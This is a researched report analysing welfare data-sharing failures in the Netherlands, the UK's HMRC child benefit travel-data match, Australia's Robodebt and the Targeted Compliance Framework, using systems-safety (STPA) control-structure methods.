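The published study goes less far than the thesis. It leaves out specific safety constraints, which Segeren and colleagues say were difficult to write for such a broad system. They also found it hard to state general hazards and losses. A nonspecific statement such as "Software uses flawed information" applies to pensions, disability assessments and fraud investigations, so SVB staff can't use it to decide which record to check first.

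An analyst mapping a wide system also has to leave things out. Segeren omitted BKWI, which runs the data exchange, and assumed that several flows of records went through SUWInet. Nobody from SVB or the social affairs ministry was interviewed, and the UWV interviewee spoke only about risk scans. Municipalities appear mainly as suppliers of population records, although they also pay benefits. The flawed-data scenario is therefore a plausible account of how harm could happen, without a traced case or an estimate of how often such cases occur. Segeren describes the result as mostly a theoretical understanding.

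The thesis's recommendation to give the Dutch data protection authority more powers and money also needs extra caution because Segeren did the research as an intern there. After completing the project, Segeren took a job in the authority's department for algorithm oversight. The argument may well be right, but a reader would want to hear it from another source as well. The flawed-data scenario doesn't depend on the recommendation.

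### A narrower map

A later study with a smaller scope, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), examined Avola, a tool that caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use to assess welfare claims. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the legislation, and the caseworker makes the final decision.

The researchers drew a first map from the municipality's public register of algorithms and other documents. They then asked six people to correct it, two each from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. The researchers merged the six maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

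A member of the ombudsman's staff suggested that a check against the population register or SUWInet could fail because the data were out of date. From this the researchers built a scenario in which a caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", misses the outdated record and turns down an eligible claimant. A correct rule gives a wrong answer if the income figure is wrong, but a caseworker who has heard that lawyers checked the rules may not think to check the figure.

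In a follow-on scenario, the claimant complains and her caseworker deals with the complaint as a single case. If nobody adds the complaints up, the developer never hears that Avola has a recurring problem. The researchers had some evidence for this scenario. In a completed assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, the municipality had to explain how it measured errors. It answered that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, which it could not know without counting them.

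De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and their scenarios are hypothetical. But the scenarios are concrete enough for the municipality to act on. For example, it could soon start counting corrected decisions, or show caseworkers the date of each record beside Avola's advice.

The narrow map leaves out the data suppliers, so it can show a caseworker overlooking an outdated record but not why the record was outdated. Segeren's wide map includes the suppliers but gives little detail about any particular record. Analysts could compromise by following one item, such as a claimant's income, from the employer through every agency that uses it, and mapping only the parts of each agency that handle it.

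The ombudsman's staff, who added the least to the maps, had a different objection. One of them called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which begins with the person affected. A colleague noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. A control structure can show that a complaint arrived late, but it has no obvious place for what the delay did to a family. The list of losses has to include that harm, which is a good reason for people who know claimants to help write it.

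### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays benefits as well as collecting taxes. It made false accusations of fraud, and it also demanded back whole childcare benefits from families who had failed to pay a small contribution of their own. Many fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Political attitudes to benefit fraud hardened in 2013, when it emerged that a group of Bulgarians had used false addresses to claim Dutch benefits on a large scale. That year the tax administration introduced the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a database in which staff recorded signs of possible fraud.

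In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the tax administration's main processes during the scandal. They describe three mechanisms that safety engineers know from other fields: several controllers acted on the same thing without coordination, a process amplified its own effects, and people misunderstood what a signal meant.

Their account is two pages long and cites only one source for the facts of the case, an investigation by the consultancy PwC. The tax administration had commissioned PwC to find out what happened to benefit recipients in the database. For the August draft of its report, *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), PwC reconstructed 450 files and used them to make estimates for all 9,084 people whom the benefits directorate had registered between 2014 and 2019. The draft's figures are provisional, because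 the final version, *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), followed in November. The sample also covers housing and health care benefits, which makes it better evidence about the database than about the childcare scandal as a whole.

### Uncoordinated divisions

According to Enbergs and colleagues, several divisions wrote to the database under different standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had entered, changed or acted on a signal. Each division's procedures then developed separately, and data quality fell.

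PwC's draft supports this and explains it better. The benefits directorate registered a tip only after its fraud desk had judged it worth investigating. The directorates for individuals and for small businesses registered tips straight away and judged them later. If they found nothing worth investigating, they closed the entry but left it visible. An entry could therefore be a tip judged worth investigating or merely a tip someone had reported, depending on which directorate had registered it.

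No instruction covered all the directorates, and the software did not log who viewed, changed or exported an entry. About 5,000 staff could read the database until the administration reduced the number.

### A list that fed on itself

The tax administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. According to Enbergs and colleagues, risk models flagged any signal connected with someone on the list and sent it to a caseworker for a manual check, and until 2019 the administration also used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

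A hypothetical example shows how such a loop can escalate. Suppose 5% of claims contain a mistake, whether or not the claimant is on the list. Officials check the claims of 1,000 people on the list and find 50 mistakes. Of 1,000 people not on the list, they check the claims of only 100 and find 5 mistakes. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will rate people like those on the list as ten times as risky. It will then select more of them for checking, and the checks will find more mistakes.

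PwC's draft confirms about half of this account. An estimated 47% of the registered benefit recipients had been on the monitoring list, for an average of about five years. Around half of those entries were made on the same day as the person's entry in the fraud database, which left little time to weigh the evidence. Changes for people on the list were not processed automatically, so each one led to further questions.

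The claim about training is less well supported. Enbergs and colleagues give no separate source for it, and PwC's investigators wrote that, as far as they knew, the fraud database neither supplied data to the benefits directorate's risk model nor received its results. This doesn't refute the claim, because the monitoring list was separate from the database, but it means any feedback loop through a model must have run through the list.

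PwC's draft contains evidence of a simpler feedback loop that needed no model. When the fraud desk decided whether to investigate a new tip, staff could look the person up in the database. An earlier entry could therefore help justify a new one, even if the earlier tip had led to no finding of fraud.

### A mark that debt collectors misread

Some people in the system were marked "1x1". Enbergs and colleagues say the mark meant that a caseworker should look further, but that staff at the national debt collection centre had been told something else. The staff took the mark as proof of fraud and refused those people payment plans suited to their incomes.

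PwC estimated that 27% of the registered benefit recipients, about 2,500 people, had the mark. For about 100 of them, the administration's own investigation had found that they received their benefits lawfully. PwC could not rule out that the mark played a part in about 1,000 refusals to restructure someone's debts.

PwC's account of the cause differs from that of Enbergs and colleagues. A 2014 work instruction for the debt collectors made an entry in the fraud database a reason to refuse debt restructuring, on the grounds that the state should not reward fraudsters by cancelling their debts. The government later said, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that such a line should never have been in the instruction. It also said staff had manuals for the database but no training.

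So at least some collectors were following a written order rather than misunderstanding a signal, and whoever wrote the order had confused suspicion with proof. PwC also describes the "1x1" mark as a sign to caseworkers that they were dealing with a fraudster, which makes the collectors' reading look less like their own mistake.

The remedy depends on why the collectors refused. If they had misread the mark, better training would help. If their instructions told them to refuse, training would only have made them refuse more consistently, and someone had to withdraw the instruction. An STPA can handle either case, because managers are also controllers and a work instruction is one of their control actions. Here the analysts attributed the mistaken belief to the collectors, when it belonged to the managers one level above them.

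### From divisions to separate agencies

This happened mostly inside one tax administration. Its leaders could have issued a common instruction at any time, and in February 2020 they switched the database off after concluding that it did not comply with the GDPR. No single manager has that authority over UWV, SVB and several hundred municipalities.

Misreading a mark is the mechanism that carries over most easily to systems shared by several agencies. A debt collector could have telephoned the benefits directorate, but an official in another agency may not know whom to ask. The tax administration passed entries to outsiders. PwC's draft counts about 100 such cases among the registered benefit recipients. Some data went to bodies that had no data-sharing agreement, and some went to private parties. One of PwC's examples involved a municipality's request for information, according to government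 answers published by the Tweede Kamer. PwC thought it very likely that the outsiders made the same wrong assumptions as the tax administration's own staff, but did not investigate what they did with the data.

Copies of a database can also remain after the original is gone. PwC's investigators found more than 25 local versions of the database on drives that the benefits directorate had supposedly cleared of it. An administration that can't find the copies on its own drives has little hope of recalling those that other agencies saved.

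The finding about lack of coordination also applies to systems in which several agencies can change the same record. If agencies can only read one another's records, problems are more likely to come from differing definitions, as in Segeren's scenario.

The feedback loop is the least certain to carry over, because a model can learn from its own flags only if somebody reports the results, and nobody does in the housing case. But agencies can create a loop without a model. For example, a municipality might investigate a woman because she is in the tax administration's database, and then tell the tax administration about the investigation. An official there may record the investigation as a second, independent sign of fraud, although the database entry prompted it. The fraud desk did receive tips from other public bodies, so a channel for such reports existed.

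### What did the analyses add to earlier inquiries?

The control-structure analyses added few facts. PwC had already described two of the three mechanisms in plainer words, reporting that every part of the tax administration used the database in its own way and that short-staffed units blindly trusted boxes ticked by other units. PwC also had to combine data from about ten computer systems to reconstruct a single person's file, which shows how little of a case any one official could see.

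Segeren's thesis likewise builds on earlier work. Segeren takes the tensions between care and efficiency, service and enforcement, and individual solutions and equality from a parliamentary committee's 2021 report, and the side effects of data sharing partly from published research. De Troya and colleagues say that their participants revealed hazards that the algorithm register alone would not have shown. That is probably true, but a short public register entry is easy to improve on. Their best evidence, the uncounted errors, came from an internal document that an auditor could have requested.

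The analyses did add a way to apply the facts elsewhere. PwC's report describes what went wrong with one tick box in one database. Enbergs and colleagues describe the tick box as a signal that sender and receiver understand differently, so an official at SVB can look for the same fault in SVB's own data exchanges. Segeren's four constraints can be used in a similar way for SUWInet because they concern the handovers rather than the conduct of any one agency.

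It is less clear whether STPA would have given a warning in time. Enbergs and colleagues already knew the outcome, which made the important tick box much easier to pick out. Researchers could test this by giving analysts who don't know the case only the manuals and work instructions that the tax administration had in 2014. If the analysts picked out the order to refuse debt restructuring among hundreds of other lines, that would be good evidence for the method.

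## How did a British data match stop child benefit for eligible families?

In the British child benefit case of 2025, one department matched the records and another acted on the result, whereas the Dutch fraud database caused most of its harm inside one tax administration. The National Audit Office's June 2026 report on how HMRC used the matches is the fullest account of what went wrong.

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error of all kinds led it to overpay £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of what it spent on the benefit.

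The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, holds records of international travel, and in 2021 HMRC began talks about using them. Under the resulting arrangement, HMRC sends the Home Office claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office looks for people who seem to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks and returns a list to HMRC, which makes the decisions about their benefit.

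### What the travel records miss

Airlines send the Home Office passengers' details before departure, so the records include bookings that were never used. Britain doesn't collect border-control data on people who leave. It has some data on people who arrive, but the systems that the Home Office uses for data sharing don't include it. A match could therefore show no more than that someone had booked a flight out and the Home Office had no record of a flight back.

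The Detail found that HMRC stopped child benefit for a mother who never boarded her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. HMRC also stopped it for a woman who missed her flight to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

Families who had travelled and returned could also look like emigrants. HMRC's pilot and first rollout used only flight data, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed to have stayed there. So could a Belfast family that flew out from Northern Ireland, returned through Dublin airport and drove home across the open land border. HMRC's chief executive reported in a September letter to parliament that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the first rollout were eligible (Marks, 2026). That is 90%, compared with 61% of all the cases HMRC had closed.

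In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), senior HMRC official Jonathan Athow told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But if about nine in ten of those claimants were eligible, the difference should have been obvious to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately. The gaps in data on travel through Ireland were already documented, and the Home Office had advised HMRC to treat a match only as a starting point for enquiries.

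### The pilot

The Digital Economy Act requires departments to begin such a project with a pilot. HMRC ran one from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79, for example because the claimant had died or no longer received the benefit. Experienced staff then searched the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. They removed another 527 claimants who still seemed to have a job in the UK.

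HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants. It suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. HMRC saw this as support for suspending payments first.

During the pilot, 1,411 eligible families temporarily lost their payments. The match was a good way to choose which families to question, but a 39% error rate is high for a decision to stop someone's money. HMRC's equality assessment had instead considered the share of all child benefit recipients affected, which it expected to be less than 1%. It also expected eligible recipients to face a small administrative burden. The share affected stayed below 1% even in the later rollout, because most families never faced an enquiry.

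### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the rollout, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The PAYE check takes some judgement because a payment might be, for instance, an occupational pension or wages from an international employer. HMRC decided that the check was too complicated for the temporary staff to do at the start, so it moved it to the end of the enquiry, after child benefit payments had stopped. When Marks explained the change to the Treasury Committee, he said the aim was to streamline the process and did not mention the staff shortage.

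HMRC also changed the letter it sent to anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information about people who keep their entitlement abroad under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The new letter had 73 questions over 14 pages, up from 14 questions in the pilot. It went to these travellers whatever their nationality, so a family that had spent a week in Spain had to answer questions meant for emigrants. HMRC hadn't tested the form or consulted its customer-service specialists. It could not tell the auditors how many people received the long version, but believes most did.

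The third change was accidental. The Home Office looked for absences in the previous 12 months during the pilot, but in the previous five years during the rollout. The longer period brought in old holidays, and even absences that had ended before the child was born. The data-sharing agreement allowed both periods, and HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. Until then, as in the made-up housing example, the share of claimants with a match had looked much as it did in the pilot, so HMRC had no obvious reason to investigate.

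Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. They felt they had the authority to do so, and nobody formally assessed the risks.

### The suspensions

The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week. From mid-September, HMRC opened between 1,400 and 5,200 a week and suspended the claimant's payment each time. Its staff made these decisions manually, so HMRC could say it used no automated decision-making. But the staff were a weak safeguard because they no longer had the payroll evidence that had cleared some families in the pilot.

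By mid-October, HMRC knew from claimants' calls and from MPs that something was wrong. Its busiest two weeks began on 13 and 20 October, when it opened more than 9,800 enquiries, about two-fifths of the total. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month. Staff then ran a simpler PAYE check on the open cases, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. HMRC also apologised to claimants, gave them four more weeks to reply and let them confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

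A response within two to four weeks is quick for a large department, but the rollout was growing so fast that even a short delay affected thousands of families. By mid-November, HMRC had settled about three-quarters of the cases it eventually found eligible. Roughly 1,000 were still open at the new year. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average to get their payments back.

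### How many families were eligible?

Published rates for the first rollout range from 38% to 71%. Some count eligible families and others count ineligible ones, and HMRC corrected its records over time.

| Date of the figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025, as first reported | 14,994 | – | – | 63% eligible, out of 23,794 suspended |
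| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 | 71% eligible, out of 23,794 suspended |
| HMRC's letter of 13 March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 40% ineligible, out of 23,800 suspended |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | 59% eligible and 38% ineligible, out of 23,794 suspended |
| 27 July 2026, HMRC | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% ineligible, out of 23,700 closed |

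The first two rows are wrong. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the March letter, HMRC had mistakenly included cases that it had screened but never opened. Marks later gave corrected totals of 10,800 eligible families for November and 12,800 for December, or 45% and 54% of the families whose payments HMRC had suspended.

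The 38% and 40% rates differ mostly in how they treat appeals. In April the National Audit Office classed 507 cases as undecided because the claimants had asked HMRC to reconsider. HMRC had first judged these claimants ineligible and apparently still counted them that way. Adding them to the 9,010 claimants the auditors counted as ineligible gives 9,517, close to HMRC's April figure of 9,500.

Even accurate interim rates would have misled people, because eligible families tend to reply quickly. In the corrected figures, 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, compared with 41% of those closed by the end of February. At the January hearing, the chair of the Treasury Committee took the 5% confirmed so far as the share of fraudulent claims. Marks correctly expected the final rate to be between 30% and 50%.

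The final figures are uncertain too. HMRC ends the benefit of people who don't reply, and in January Marks said HMRC treated them as having left the country. Some may have missed a letter or given up on the form, but HMRC's table doesn't separate them from people who admitted living abroad. HMRC may also have restored some payments by mistake, because a telephone call was weak evidence of eligibility.

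The number of eligible families who lost payments also varies by source, but the best current estimate is about 14,400. The National Audit Office's press summary gives "over 8000". This leaves out the 5,327 people who lost payments and were later cleared by the late PAYE check, and matches the 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed as eligible in other ways. The 17,000 in many news reports is HMRC's uncorrected December count.

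Keeping the PAYE check at the start would have spared at least most of the 5,327. It might also have spared some of the people who proved their eligibility before HMRC brought the check back. But thousands of eligible families would still have lost payments, as a smaller number did in the pilot, because HMRC stopped the money before asking any questions.

The confirmed ineligible share fell from 54% of matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, which HMRC attributes to the telephone confirmations. The simpler check also cleared a larger share of people, 22% compared with 13%, and the five-year period may have contributed. Moving the check doesn't explain the fall, because both percentages are of all matches, including the people it cleared.

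### A board that approved the data share

The Debt and Fraud Information Sharing Review Board, a cross-government body, reviews data sharing under the Digital Economy Act's debt and fraud powers. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury co-chair it, and it meets every month with experts from inside and outside government. The board considers whether an exchange is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and whether the data will be safe, then makes a recommendation to the Cabinet Office. It doesn't supervise how a department uses the data to investigate people.

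HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April 2025, then decided at a workshop in May to move the PAYE check. In June it asked the board to let the match become routine, and it received final approval in July without having told the board about the changes. The approval was therefore based on results from a process that HMRC had already decided to alter.

HMRC did not have to report this. The code of practice required it to report variations during the pilot, but neither the board's approval nor the agreement with the Home Office required it to report later changes to its own process. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout. It has since required departments to declare any variations in an annual check. HMRC opened all 23,794 enquiries in about three months, so an annual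 check could easily have come too late.

The auditors drew the steps of the enquiry but not a control structure. The table below is an original analysis that applies Leveson and Thomas's method to the auditors' findings.

| Body | What it controlled | What it learned | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Recommendation to approve the data share | Results of the pilot | News that the PAYE check had moved |
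| Home Office | Matching travel records to claims | HMRC's claimant details | A duty on HMRC to report changes in its process |
| HMRC managers | Staff, letters and the order of checks | Ineligible claims found, losses prevented, number of calls | How long eligible families went unpaid |
| HMRC caseworkers | Suspending and restoring payments | Matches, then families' replies | Payroll evidence before the suspension |

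The main unsafe control action is HMRC suspending child benefit for a family that still lives in the UK. A loss scenario can start with the Home Office's advice that a match alone proves nothing. HMRC's pilot followed that advice by adding the payroll check. Workshop staff then judged that the check would work equally well at the end of an enquiry, and no senior owner was there to question them. The board could not question them either, because it still had only the pilot's results.

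In mid-November 2025, after HMRC had begun apologising, an internal report to the Cabinet Office still described the data exchange as working "as expected and agreed". The Detail obtained the report through freedom of information requests. The description was defensible for the exchange alone, because the Home Office had sent the agreed kind of matches and even the five-year period complied with the agreement. The report also predicted that about 64% of cases would prove ineligible, which was far too high.

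HMRC did have some internal feedback. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a Treasury minister's written answer, confirms that HMRC's data protection impact assessment described weekly information sharing between the teams. When an MP asked whether the teams had used it to raise the wrongful suspensions, Tomlinson replied only that the mechanism was in place and that HMRC doesn't routinely publish such information. So it is unclear whether staff gave no warning or managers failed to act on one. Treasury ministers heard about the problem in late October, according to another answer by Tomlinson.

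A duty to tell the board might not have prevented the harm. The board could have asked for a new pilot, but HMRC's enquiry process was outside its remit. The board had also already recommended the match knowing that nearly two in five of the pilot's enquiries concerned eligible people. Better communication between departments would have dealt with only part of the problem, because many of the failures were within HMRC, including the untested form and the lack of an owner.

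### The case for continuing

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. This works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or nearly three years of payments to a family with two children, so the estimate presumably depends on how long HMRC thinks the payments would have continued. The saving is less than half the £128 million HMRC had expected in the first year. But government normally looks for a return of at least £3 for every £1 spent on work against fraud and error, and HMRC forecast a return of about £14 per £1 for the whole project.

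HMRC also argued that the alternative was to ask every claimant to confirm their eligibility from time to time. That would mean millions of forms, most from families whose circumstances hadn't changed. This is a good reason to use travel data to choose whom to contact, but it doesn't justify stopping payments before claimants have had a chance to answer.

HMRC points to the low number of complaints and to the £3,200 in compensation it had paid to 51 people by April 2026. These figures are a poor measure of how many families suffered, because claimants had to come forward and show financial loss or distress. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout.

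Politicians and auditors criticised how HMRC had run the project but did not ask it to stop. Dunton (2025) reported in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* that the chair of the Treasury Committee had called the rollout "cavalier". The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, told Dunton that the project had been "poorly managed" but was a promising way to reduce fraud and error. The head of the National Audit Office said HMRC was right to look for new methods.

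The auditors made six recommendations, all to HMRC. They said it should reassess the risks, costs and benefits if it can't get the staff a project needs, and make clear to its staff how much risk it will accept. It should measure claimants' experience alongside the money saved, and design an easy way for eligible people to prove their case. It should also study how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups of claimants, and share what it has learned with the rest of government. None of the recommendations would change what the review board examines or the feedback the Home Office receives.

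### The second rollout

HMRC resumed enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 new ones a week. It now gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends payments, and those who don't reply get another month before it makes a decision. HMRC again checks PAYE records at the start of the process. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in the match, and HMRC removes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. Families need to send two kinds of evidence instead of four, and since April they have been able to send it online.

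By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, according to Marks. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which he compared favourably with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% was calculated with people whom the late PAYE check cleared, and the new process removes such people before an enquiry begins. Without them, the earlier rate was about 51%. The early results don't show that HMRC is choosing cases any better once the payroll check is done, though most of the new enquiries were still open. The clearest improvement is that eligible families who reply in time keep their payments.

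Marks also expects the project to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and promised a new estimate for the 2026 Autumn Budget. The Public Accounts Committee called for written evidence by 3 July for its inquiry, *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, but had listed no hearings at that point. DWP is considering whether to use the same travel data to check its own claimants.

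To recover some of the lost savings, HMRC is working with the Home Office on proposals that include looking further back for absences. The longer period would be deliberate this time, with safeguards against opening enquiries into absences that ended before the claim began. Marks assured MPs that any change would stay within the existing data-sharing agreement, but the unplanned change to five years was also within that agreement.

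## Why did Australian agencies keep making unlawful automated decisions?

HMRC had the legal power to use travel records but ran into trouble over how it used them. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 even though its central calculation had no legal basis. In 2022 Australian agencies began making unlawful automated decisions again, this time about job seekers who had missed appointments or other compulsory tasks.

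Two departments and the tax office shared the work in Robodebt. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy. The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, paid the benefits and also designed and ran the scheme. The Australian Taxation Office supplied income data.

### Income averaging

Recipients reported their earnings to DHS every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's data gave a person's income for a whole year. DHS's software divided the yearly figure by 26 and looked for fortnights in which the average was higher than the reported earnings (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). DHS then asked the person to show that the original report was right, and demanded money back if they did not.

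Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules differ.) A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, correctly reports no earnings, and receives A$500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the software assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been A$50 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that DHS overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

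Averaging a year's income gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who move on and off benefits seldom do. DHS could have used the yearly figure as a reason to ask someone for payslips, but it treated the figure as proof unless the person could disprove it. It checked income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were at least five years old.

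### Who knew what about Robodebt?

| Body | What it knew | What it did not know | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSS | From 2014, its own legal advice that averaging might conflict with social security law | In 2015, the truth about DHS's proposal | Let the scheme go ahead without a change in the law |
| DHS | By March 2015, that DSS had advised that averaging was unlawful | Little that mattered | Helped write a proposal to ministers that mentioned neither averaging nor the advice |
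| Tax office | That DHS was not being open about its use of the data | How DHS used the data | Supplied the data |
| Tribunal | From 2017, that averaging did not prove the debt in some of its cases | What happened to people who never appealed | Set aside single debts |
| Ombudsman | In early 2017, that many people were complaining and that the scheme's legality was in doubt | The 2014 advice at first, and later the instructions behind it | Left its draft text on legality out of its report |

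The tax office is the clearest case of an agency lacking information. DHS did not tell the tax office how it would use the data, and the protocol between them described the use inaccurately, according to Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt said there was a serious question about whether the tax office had disclosed the data lawfully.

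In other cases, officials withheld what they knew. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 based on a proposal that hid the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and in March 2026 it found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

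The Ombudsman was deceived and also too timid. According to the Royal Commission, Wilson did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. They later received it with newer, favourable advice and a false explanation that the older advice concerned a different proposal. The officials withheld the lawyers' instructions, which would have shown that this explanation was false. DHS also withheld documents, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

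The Ombudsman's office drafted a passage about Robodebt's legality but left it out of the report it published in April 2017. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy". Nine years later, the anti-corruption commission still summarised the Ombudsman's report as finding that the system complied with legislation.

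The tribunal's rulings could have ended the scheme if anyone in authority had acted on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a system for bringing important rulings to senior officials' attention, and the publication of significant first-tier rulings. Without these measures, DHS could lose a case, cancel that one debt and continue the scheme.

### How Robodebt ended

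In September 2019, five years after DSS received its first legal advice, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government soon stopped raising debts based on averages alone. By then it had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

The Australian government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the regulator of Australia's banks. It also repaid what it had wrongly collected. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

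### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians on income support usually have to look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for not doing so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Contracted employment services providers set most people's tasks and record the ones they miss, and Services Australia decides whether to cut or cancel payments. A largely automated computer system connects the three.

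The penalties build up in stages:

1. A provider records a demerit if someone misses a task without a valid reason.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable.
3. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. Anyone it finds able to meet the requirements enters the "Penalty Zone".
4. In the Penalty Zone, a failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, and a second costs two weeks'. A third leads to cancellation, after which the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

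Four weeks is a long time for someone on this income. In 2025 the usual rates of the main payment were between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight, while the poverty line for a single adult was A$978 by one estimate.

### One word in the law

Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for the third failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in section 42AF of the Social Security (Administration) Act, so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The government gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

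Nobody changed the software when the law began to require a second decision before a payment was cancelled. When an official at Services Australia recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment at once. The process was not fully automatic, because a person had spoken to the job seeker and weighed the excuse, but nobody made the second decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found these cancellations unlawful.

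There were 985 of these cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of the people using providers' services. Some press reports give far higher numbers because they include cancellations under section 42AM, which covers people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks. The Ombudsman also noted concerns about section 42AM cancellations but did not investigate them.

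### Who was supposed to notice?

DEWR had drafted the amendment itself. Its policy team told the lawyers that it intended no change in practice, and assumed the lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Each team lacked information that the other had, and neither checked with the other.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021 DEWR sent it a draft of the bill, saying that the change would add flexibility and that DEWR did not want to alter any processes for now. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the agencies met on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman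 found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view, and no sign that it raised the matter again.

When asked what the law would require, DEWR described its own intention instead. Services Australia accepted the answer because DEWR was responsible for the policy. But Services Australia would make the decisions, and a court would judge them by the words of the act.

The agencies' quality checks could not catch the mistake later. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the written instructions for what the program should do, so its tests could not detect that the law behind a rule had changed. Services Australia did check decisions against legislation, but its staff believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they had no reason to mark a cancellation as an error. Its agreement with DEWR required only that it supply case studies when DEWR asked.

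### Ten months to stop

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while they were advising DEWR about something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning but thought the draft advice was certainly enough reason to stop. By waiting longer, DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself.

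DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman until late November 2024. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

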